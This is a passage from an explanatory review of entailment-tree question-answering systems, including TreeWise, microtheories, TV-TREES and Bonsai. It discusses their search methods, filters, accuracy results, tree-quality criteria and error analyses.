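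GPT-4 was too slow and expensive to use as the filter, since a search requires hundreds of judgments for each question. The researchers therefore used distillation, training smaller models to imitate GPT-4. They had GPT-4 score about 24,000 decompositions in each domain with the rubric, then trained RoBERTa and ChatGPT on those scores. The distilled ChatGPT reached 48 on science and 51 on HotpotQA. RoBERTa did better than GPT-4, possibly because a model trained on thousands of imperfect labels learns the general pattern without copying each error.

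### How TreeWise searches

TreeWise keeps NELLIE's backward chaining but can work from ordinary documents. It uses prompts to a language model in place of most of the parts that NELLIE had to train on science data. In one published tree, the hypothesis is that Rhinelander Waldo was New York City's fire commissioner when Providenza Panno died.

TreeWise first retrieves up to 30 passages and checks whether any of them entails the hypothesis alone. If none does, it checks whether the hypothesis paraphrases one it has already considered and, if so, reuses the earlier work. Otherwise, a language model generates about 30 statements that follow from the passages and might help prove the hypothesis. This is called forward chaining because it goes from the evidence to the hypothesis. For Panno, one passage says that she was the oldest victim of the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory fire in March 1911, and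 another gives Waldo's time in office, from January 1910 to May 1911.

ChatGPT then proposes about 40 decompositions, or about 80 for the top hypothesis, using prompts that encourage it to draw on these statements. A step can now combine several of the statements and have three premises. TreeWise merges duplicate steps, filters out those that do not hold, and repeats the process for each premise of the steps that remain. The search ends when it has expanded 80 hypotheses, or earlier if it has found a tree that no remaining branch could beat.

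The finished tree connects the two passages through the statements that Panno was a victim and that Waldo was commissioner during the fire. The tree is easy to check, though the reader has to work out which event "the tragic event" refers to in one premise.

### Did the new filters help?

Weir and colleagues ran TreeWise with the distilled filters and with the older ones. They used 340 EntailmentBank questions, with either WorldTree or Wikipedia as evidence, and 419 HotpotQA questions for which GPT-4 had written wrong answer options. They measured accuracy as the percentage of correct answers. To measure tree quality, they had GPT-4 score every step with the RDTE rubric and gave each tree the score of its worst step.

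| Test | Accuracy, old filters | Accuracy, distilled | Tree quality, old filters | Tree quality, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, WorldTree | 72.8 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 75.2 |
| EntailmentBank, Wikipedia | 69.0 | 73.2 | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 46.1 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 66.6 |

Both measures rose on all three tests. With WorldTree, the distilled filters gave about 22 more correct answers. NELLIE scored 71.4% on EntailmentBank, and TreeWise with the old filters was hardly more accurate, so judging steps better seems to have helped more than redesigning the search.

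The researchers also tested two simpler systems in which ChatGPT writes a tree, either all at once or step by step, without a systematic search. Each system makes five attempts per answer option and keeps the best-scoring tree. TreeWise beat both by more than 15 points on the EntailmentBank questions with Wikipedia as evidence. On HotpotQA, the step-by-step system reached 49.4% without the distilled filter, ahead of TreeWise with its old filters and within two points of TreeWise's best result. The case for a full search is therefore much weaker on HotpotQA, where TreeWise answers only about half the questions correctly.

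A more basic problem with the tree-quality results is that GPT-4 both labelled the filters' training data and graded the trees that passed the filters. Its grades could be expected to improve somewhat even if the filters had learned only its quirks. GPT-4 is also not a close substitute for a human judge. The rank correlation between its scores and human scores was .61 on science steps and .44 on HotpotQA steps, where 1 would mean the same ordering.

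*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in the grading of chatbot answers. The researchers trained small models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same large models judge the results. The judges clearly favoured models trained on their own text in two of the three pairings, but there was almost no effect between GPT-4o and Llama. TreeWise's filters select steps and do not write them, so the size of the bias may not carry over, but the setup is similar enough to justify using an independent grader.

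The gains in accuracy do not depend on GPT-4's grades, and the filters' F0.5 scores are based on human labels. But Weir and colleagues report no human grading of the finished trees like the one that found 39 of 50 NELLIE trees acceptable, so they have not shown that people would find these trees sounder. The 75.2 is an average grade, not the percentage of trees that were sound.

### Microtheories: when a model writes the facts

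A search can ground an answer only if the evidence contains the facts the answer needs, and collections like WorldTree take a lot of work to build by hand. In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) instead had GPT-4 write about 20,600 facts that would support the correct answers to 854 science questions. They removed duplicates and facts that others entailed, then used TreeWise to find which of the remaining facts helped prove the most answers. They call the resulting list of at most 1,000 facts a microtheory.

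When TreeWise could use the full pool as well as Wikipedia, it grounded 92% of correct answers to new science questions, up from 84%, and its accuracy rose from 69.2% to 78%. With a microtheory of 1,000 facts, accuracy was 73%. In medicine, the full pool also improved grounding, but larger microtheories brought no clear gain. Medical exam questions depend more on specific facts that few other questions share. The researchers did not test accuracy in medicine.

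GPT-4 supplied three quarters of the facts used in the science trees that drew on the full pool. These trees are grounded in a stored list, but because those facts came from the model, a false one can support an answer, as could happen in Entailer. Unlike with Entailer, an expert can read the list and correct it in advance. Until someone does, a "grounded" claim is one that can be traced to the list, and it may have no support outside the model.

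## Reasoning over video and uncertain evidence

*TV-TREES* (Sanders, Weir and Van Durme, 2024) describes a system of the same name that builds entailment trees from television clips and their transcripts. A model must put what the pictures and dialogue show into words before a tree can use it, so the statements at the tree's end points may be false. NELLIE hardly had this problem with WorldTree's hand-written facts.

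The test questions come from *TVQA*, a dataset that Lei, Yu and colleagues (2018) made from six American series, including *Friends*, *House* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Crowd workers watched subtitled clips of 60 to 90 seconds and wrote about 152,500 questions, each with one right answer and four wrong ones. Part of each question identifies a moment in the clip, as in "What was House saying before he leaned over the bed?"

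Other people then tried to answer the questions. They got 33% right without seeing the clip, which is above the 20% expected from guessing, probably because some of them knew the shows. They got 62% with only the video, 73% with only the subtitles and 89% with both.

### From a clip to a tree

One question is how Monica responds when Chandler asks if something is okay, and the answer is that she laughs and says it is. GPT-3.5 rewrites each answer option as a hypothesis, and TV-TREES searches for an entailment tree for each hypothesis.

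To find the relevant passage, a ranking model first compares the hypothesis with every run of six consecutive lines in the transcript and keeps the best match. The system later uses only video frames from the same part of the clip. If no passage matches well enough, it uses all the frames and none of the dialogue.

People often imply things in conversation, so GPT-3.5 writes five short inferences from the passage. The researchers give it the hypothesis as a yes-or-no question because they found that it made up much less this way than when given a statement.

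The inferences then go through three filters. An entailment classifier checks whether an inference entails the hypothesis. GPT-3.5 then checks whether the dialogue supports the inference. Finally, GPT-3.5 checks the entailment again, because the classifier tends to ignore words like "not". An inference that passes all three becomes the evidence for the hypothesis.

If none passes, GPT-3.5 splits the hypothesis into two simpler ones and the system repeats the process for each. For example, a hypothesis about Monica's response might become one statement about what she says and another about her laughing. A tree can have up to three levels.

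When TV-TREES can't support a statement from the dialogue or by splitting it further, it checks the video frames. LLaVA-7B, a small model that can process images, answers a question about each frame and may respond that it doesn't have enough information. If the answer is yes for more than 10% of the frames, TV-TREES accepts the statement and cites the highest-scoring frame.

The low threshold suits brief events like a laugh, but it also gives LLaVA many chances to make a mistake. Suppose there are 20 frames and LLaVA has a 10% chance of wrongly answering yes on each. If these mistakes are independent, there is about a 32% chance that it will make at least three, enough to accept a false statement. LLaVA also sees only one frame at a time, so it may be unable to tell whether a door is opening or closing.

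TV-TREES chooses the option with a complete tree or, if there is none, the option whose tree is closest to complete. Unlike NELLIE, it therefore always gives an answer, but some of its answers lack a complete tree.

### How accurate the answers were

Sanders and colleagues tested the system on 3,000 TVQA questions. The results are from 2024, and most of the figures for other systems come from those systems' own papers.

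| System | Trained on TVQA | Video used | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV-TREES | No | Full clip | 49.4 |
| TV-TREES, dialogue only | No | Full clip | 44.9 |
| VideoChat2 | No | Full clip | 40.6 |
| FrozenBiLM | No | Full clip | 26.3 |
| FrozenBiLM | No | Relevant part | 59.7 |
| STAGE | Yes | Full clip | 70.5 |
| LLaMA-VQA | Yes | Relevant part | 82.2 |

TV-TREES beat VideoChat2, the best system without task training, by almost 9 points on full clips. It trailed LLaMA-VQA, the best fine-tuned system, by 33 points, partly because LLaMA-VQA did not have to search the full clip. FrozenBiLM's two results suggest how much this difference can matter. STAGE is the fairer comparison among the trained systems, and it beat TV-TREES by 21 points.

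Adding images to the dialogue raised TV-TREES's accuracy by only 4.5 points, compared with 16 points for people. The system's trees show where it makes mistakes.

### Criteria for a good tree

The researchers adapted the criteria of acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, which TreeWise's filters also use, and expressed them in terms of information. The information that x still adds for someone who already knows y is

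I(x | y) = −log P(x | y)

This is 0 if y makes x certain, and it grows as x becomes less likely. Let V be the video, D the dialogue, and h₁ and h₂ the premises for a hypothesis h₀. An end point h is acceptable if the clip leaves no doubt about it:

I(h | V ∪ D) = 0

The premises are relevant if each contributes something that the other does not, so that both together leave less uncertainty than either one alone:

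I(h₀ | h₁, h₂) < I(h₀ | h₁) and I(h₀ | h₁, h₂) < I(h₀ | h₂)

They are sufficient if nothing in the hypothesis is still uncertain once both are known:

I(h₀ | h₁, h₂) = 0

Acceptability also requires every statement to be complete and verifiable. The paper's formula for this, which requires I(h) to lie between 0 and 1, doesn't capture the idea. With logarithms to base 2, it would exclude any statement that was less than 50% likely before anyone saw the clip, including most statements about what happens in a sitcom.

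The sufficiency condition is strict, and an example in the system's own instructions violates it. The example shows GPT-3.5 how to split a hypothesis by dividing "Lauren closed the door after discussing the party with Kelly" into two sentences, one that Lauren closed the door and one that she discussed the party with Kelly. Neither sentence gives the order of the two events. If both orders were equally likely, 1 bit of information would be missing, and the formula allows none. This weakness matters on TVQA, where 40% of the questions use "before" or "after".

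Nobody calculated these probabilities for actual trees. Crowd workers rated 200 finished trees instead, and the average scores out of 100 were 58.7 for acceptability, 96.0 for relevance and 93.2 for sufficiency.

The two high scores partly reflect lenient instructions. Workers counted two statements as related if both mentioned the same person, place or thing. When judging sufficiency, they had to assume that all the statements referred to the same moment, so the step about Lauren would probably pass. The RDTE rubric is far more demanding, so these scores can't be compared with its results.

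To measure acceptability, workers rated each end point from 1 (the evidence contradicts it) to 5 (the evidence directly shows or suggests it). The score of 58.7 is a rescaled average of these ratings, not the percentage of end points that were true. Trees that used only dialogue scored 65.6, and those that also used images scored 51.8.

GPT-4 rated 600 trees, including these 200, and scored trees with images higher (61.0) than dialogue trees (58.4), the reverse of the human ratings. Its overall average of 59.7 is close to the human average only because it scored dialogue trees lower than people did and trees with images higher. This is a good reason not to rely on GPT-4 alone to grade visual evidence.

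### Sound steps from a misread picture

The researchers also read 120 complete trees that supported wrong answers. In 52% of them, the system had misread the evidence by drawing inferences that the dialogue did not support (19%), mistaking who a character was (7%) or what colour something was (6%), or making other visual errors (20%). Another 26% had a faulty entailment judgment, often because of a missed "not". The rest involved ambiguous questions or miscellaneous errors.

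An entailment tree can be logically valid but rest on a misread image. For example, crowd workers had to check a screenshot for the statement that the button by a door is orange. If the button were red and LLaVA identified it as orange, any conclusion that follows from an orange button would still follow. The filters for dialogue would not catch the mistake, and TV-TREES has no similar filters for images.

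A reader could therefore check every step of a TV-TREES tree, find nothing wrong and still accept a false answer. This could not happen with NELLIE as long as its stored facts were true. The reader of a TV-TREES tree also has to look at the frame, but the tree identifies which one, and most people can see whether something in it is red or orange.

Recognising characters is harder because TV-TREES has no component for it. The researchers tried replacing names in the questions for LLaVA with phrases such as "the man", but accuracy fell from 49.4% to 48.1%.

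### Finding the right moment without a transcript

TV-TREES uses dialogue to select which part of the video to examine, but many videos have little or no dialogue. Liu, Ilievski and Snoek (2025), in *Commonsense Video Question Answering through Video-Grounded Entailment Tree Reasoning*, built a system that needs no transcript. It captions the frames and uses the captions to find the event mentioned in the question. It then searches before, after or around that event, depending on the question.

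A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, uses this part of the video to estimate how likely each statement in the tree is to be true. Like Entailer, the system keeps a split only if the split results in a higher score for the statement than the model's direct estimate.

Liu and colleagues added their method to five existing models, raising average accuracy across three tests by 0.8 to 4.4 points. The gains were larger when they had a language model rewrite the wrong answer options to make the right one harder to guess from the wording. On NExT-QA, a test about causes and the order of events, the method raised Video-LLaMA's accuracy from 57.8% to 59.3% with the original options and from 41.4% to 47.0% with the rewritten ones.

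Further tests suggest that splitting a hypothesis and finding the right moment in the video help mainly in combination. Another model, Video-LLaVA, scored 51.1% alone on the rewritten NExT-QA questions. With trees added, it scored 51.7% when checking every statement against the whole video and 55.4% when checking against the selected part. When the trees had just two levels, checking against the selected part gave only 52.0%.

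### Bonsai: likelihoods in place of verdicts

A short clip makes many things likely without making them certain, but TV-TREES must either accept or reject each statement. *BONSAI* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) replaced these yes-or-no decisions with likelihoods. The work appeared at AAAI, an AI conference, in March 2026.

Bonsai turns its sources, which can include text, images, video and audio, into short written observations, each linked to where it came from. It splits a hypothesis into simple claims and retrieves the most relevant observations for each claim, usually three to ten. GPT-4o assigns each claim an initial likelihood based on a short description of the situation, then updates it one observation at a time, with an explanation for each change.

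This method comes from "anchoring and adjustment", which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974 as a way people make estimates and a source of error, because people tend to adjust too little. It seems to work reasonably well in Bonsai. On 3,600 ambiguous images, Bonsai's likelihoods were closer to human judgments than those from simpler prompts or a trained classifier.

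In one example from a hospital drama, the claim is that a patient's brain activity is slowing down. An observation that her scan shows unusual activity leaves the likelihood at 20%. The next observation, that she is having a seizure, lowers the likelihood to 10% because seizures usually involve too much activity. The last observation, that her activity is slowing down during the seizure, raises it to 90%. A reader can see which observation raised the likelihood. But that observation restates the claim, so the 90% depends on whether the model understood the dialogue.

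The likelihoods can also depend on the other answer options, because Bonsai can tell GPT-4o that one of the options must be true. In an example from a news video, the claim that the Webb space telescope's primary camera will capture its first photons reaches a likelihood of 80%. The observations behind it are about a rocket, the telescope and the telescope's name on the rocket, and none mentions a camera or photons. A likelihood of 80% is reasonable if the other options are about unrelated events, but it greatly overstates what the video shows.

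### Why longer answers lose

Suppose a hypothesis H consists of two claims, A and B, and O stands for the observations. Bonsai's product rule is

P(H | O) = P(A | B, O) × P(B | O)

For example, one answer might be that Monica laughs and says it is okay. Using invented numbers, if there is a 90% chance that she says it is okay, and a 60% chance that she laughs given that she says so, the answer has a likelihood of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The rule uses the chance that she laughs given what she says because the two may be connected, as she is probably more likely to laugh if she agrees than if she objects.

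As in Entailer, multiplying scores puts longer answers at a disadvantage. An answer with four claims, each scoring 0.9 given the others, gets about 0.66 and ranks below an answer with a single claim at 0.7. This is correct as probability, since a more detailed statement can be wrong in more ways. But GPT-4o may give a true detail a score below 1 because the observations barely mention it, and a longer answer has more such details. In TVQA, correct answers are slightly longer on average than wrong ones (5.2 words versus 4.6).

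For TVQA, Sanders and Van Durme therefore averaged the claims' scores. Their paper mentions both multiplication and averaging for EntailmentBank. But an average can hide a claim with a very low score. If four claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.1, the average is 0.78, while the product is 0.08 and NELLIE's rule of taking the minimum would give 0.1. They acknowledge this weakness, and that averaging ignores how the claims depend on each other. As an alternative, they had GPT-4o act as a judge that reads all the claims and scores and then picks an answer.

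### Does the tree help GPT-4o?

Sanders and Van Durme used 1,000 questions from each dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with earlier systems' published results for comparison.

| System | EntailmentBank | TVQA |
|---|---|---|
| TreeWise | 79.2 | – |
| TV-TREES | – | 49.4 |
| IG-VLM, no tree | – | 57.8 |
| Bonsai | 87.7 | 65.5 |
| Bonsai with GPT-4o judge | 95.6 | 68.8 |
| GPT-3.5 answering directly | 88.7 | – |
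| GPT-4o answering directly | 96.0 | – |

Bonsai did much better than the earlier tree systems, but it also used newer models, GPT-4o for text and Molmo for images. It is therefore unclear from these results how much of the improvement came from using likelihoods. The paper doesn't report results for TV-TREES with Bonsai's models or for GPT-4o answering TVQA questions directly, either of which would help to answer this.

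On science questions, GPT-4o did better alone than as part of Bonsai, by about 8 points without the judge. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o answered standard questions from ARC, the school science test that EntailmentBank draws on, from memory, while Bonsai had to work with the WorldTree facts. The researchers did not give GPT-4o these facts because they come to more than 150,000 tokens (the word pieces a model reads). Many current models accept that much text, so a fairer comparison is now possible. Still, anyone who only wanted correct answers to these questions would have had no reason to build a tree.

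The judge almost closes the gap, but the tree may not be the reason. GPT-4o can answer most of the questions without the tree, and as the judge it can choose the answer it would have given anyway, regardless of the scores. On the test questions alone, Bonsai with the judge scored 94.7% and GPT-4o scored 93.8%. If these were the 340 questions that TreeWise used, the difference is about three questions. On the questions from the training set, GPT-4o was ahead by one percentage point.

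The authors concede that the judge makes the system less transparent. It also means that the tree no longer determines the answer, so the explanations are not faithful by construction the way NELLIE's were.

They also concede that Bonsai cannot guarantee entailment, and say that TreeWise's trees may be more useful for tasks like EntailmentBank. Bonsai has no filter that checks whether a hypothesis follows from its parts, though TreeWise's filters also make mistakes. The paper reports no human ratings of Bonsai's finished trees, so it is unclear whether they are sounder than those of TV-TREES.

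### Looking again for evidence

Bonsai can return to the source if its observations are not specific enough to support any answer. Sanders and Van Durme tested this on 46 news videos from the MultiVENT collection, asking which of five statements was true of the event in each video. Bonsai's accuracy was 76% with general observations and 89% after it made new observations targeted at the individual claims. The best competing model, Qwen VL 2-7B, scored 87%, and people averaged 93%. With so few videos, the new observations added about six correct answers, and Bonsai beat Qwen by one.

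Looking for evidence of a particular claim can lead a model to make it up. In TV-TREES, GPT-3.5 hallucinated more when it was given the hypothesis as a statement. The higher accuracy suggests that the second look helped more than it hurt here, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the new observations were true.

In *ASSEMBLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often correct answers about long videos came with the right evidence. Like Bonsai, their system reasons from written descriptions linked to parts of the video, but it does not build entailment trees. It chooses two of six operations, such as finding an event or tracing a cause, and cites descriptions in its answer. The researchers counted an answer as grounded if it was correct and at least half of its citations overlapped in time with evidence that annotators had marked.

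On the VRBench test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same descriptions, answered 77.8% of the questions correctly, but only 29.7% of its answers were both correct and grounded. ASSEMBLE, which uses a much smaller, specially trained model, reached 79.0% and 35.2%. The same trained model scored 72.7% and 26.7% when it reasoned in free text with the same number of calls, so the structure helped with both measures.

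Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is weaker than entailment. A citation can point to the right ten seconds of video without supporting the answer. The extra reasoning could also make answers worse. In one VRBench run, the steps after the model's initial answer corrected 5 wrong answers but changed 17 right ones to wrong.
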